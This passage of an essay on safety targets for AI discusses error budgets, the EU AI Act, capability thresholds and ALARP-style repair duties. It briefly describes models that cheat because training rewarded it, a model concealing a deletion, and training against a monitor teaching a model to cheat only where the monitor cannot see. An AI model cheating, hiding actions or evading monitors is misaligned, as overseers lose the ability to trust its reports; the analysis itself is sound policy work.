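An error budget suits failures that remain after reasonable efforts to prevent them. If a model guesses or cheats because its training rewarded that behavior, the failure is systematic by the engineers' definition. The proper response is to change the design, not to budget for the failure, even if it is rare.

Another reason to keep such errors out of a budget is that the measured rate can fall while the real one doesn't. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of tasks and a monitor detects half of the cases, so the recorded rate is 0.5%. If the developer then trains the model until the monitor finds nothing, the model may have stopped cheating altogether or only in the ways the monitor can detect. In the second case, it still cheats in at least 0.5% of tasks, but the recorded rate is zero. Errors from a worn-out part don't become harder to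 detect in response to inspection.

A flat ban on such errors isn't realistic either, because the retraining experiments reduced them without eliminating them, and nobody yet knows how to remove the rest. A model that flatters users slightly too often is also less dangerous than one that conceals a deletion. Withdrawing both would do more harm than good, at least if people rely on the first for useful work.

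It seems reasonable for safety targets to require developers to repair errors instead of permitting a certain level of them. When a developer finds that its training rewards a harmful behaviour, it should change the reward unless it can show that the burden would be grossly disproportionate. Until the repair works, it should limit the damage that the remaining errors can do. The developer would still have to measure those errors, preferably with tests it didn't use in training, but finding few of them wouldn't end its duty to repair them.

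### What laws and companies require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes close to requiring an error budget. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance. The thresholds must suit the system's purpose, but the Act doesn't specify them. Providers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

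*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has publicly decided on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI. Almost all existing standards prescribe a process, such as documenting risks, without limiting how often the resulting system may fail. The paper argues that engineers and companies can't make this decision alone, and that regulators should start a public debate about it. The debate would be hard for uses such as emergency medicine, where people used to rely on instinct and there is no accident record to base a limit on.

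The risks people already put up with are a poor substitute. IEC 61508 defines a tolerable risk as one that society accepts given its current values. Ladkin points out that German roads, with more than 5,000 deaths a year when he wrote, would count as safe by this definition, because people kept driving on them.

The companies that build the most capable models mostly use capability thresholds. If a model can do something dangerous, such as giving serious help with a cyberattack, the company has to add safeguards. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels are examples. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests that these levels could serve the same role as SILs in industry. They are only partly alike, because a SIL limits how often a safeguard may fail, while a capability level classifies how much harm a model could do. Capability levels are similar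 to the severity column of the FAA's table, but they don't set allowed rates as the table does.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that car and aircraft makers can look up in a standard how much assurance a given level of risk requires. Developers of frontier AI have no such standard and decide for themselves how much is enough. They know their systems best, but they also gain the most from an early release.

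### Does "inevitable" excuse weak targets?

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the claim that AI errors are inevitable. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that society will demand failure rates of about one in a billion from high-impact AI, and that nobody can achieve such certainty for sufficiently complex systems. It describes a "death valley" between failure rates above 1%, which are feasible to verify, and the rates below one in a million that dangerous uses require. It adds that commercial aviation has reached only about one failure in a million after a century of learning from crashes. A company could use this argument to dismiss strict targets as unrealistic, and a critic could use it to oppose any use of AI in dangerous jobs.

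The 1% figure can't be a general limit on verification, since 30,000 trials without an error can establish an error rate below 1 in 10,000 for a stable mix of tasks. The paper's claim about one in a billion is stronger, because testing can't establish a rate that low. Aviation can't establish such a rate by testing either, but it became safe by ensuring that no single failure brings down an aircraft.

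Companies have fair reasons to admit that some errors will remain. A company that promises zero errors has a reason to hide the ones it finds, and a model can get close to zero only by refusing many harmless requests. A realistic limit is also easier to enforce, because exceeding it indicates a problem beyond the errors already expected.

Accepting that some errors will always remain can lead people to treat particular errors as acceptable. British safety law distinguishes the two ideas. The Health and Safety Executive says that reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) does not mean zero risk, and that accidents will sometimes happen even when an employer has done everything the law requires. Yet the employer must still adopt every useful precaution unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

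Under such a rule, a developer that called hallucinations inevitable would have to explain why it had left out a known remedy, such as having the model answer twice and compare its answers. The extra computation and the loss of some correct answers might be too much for an app that identifies songs, but they would be hard to call grossly disproportionate for one that recommends drug doses.
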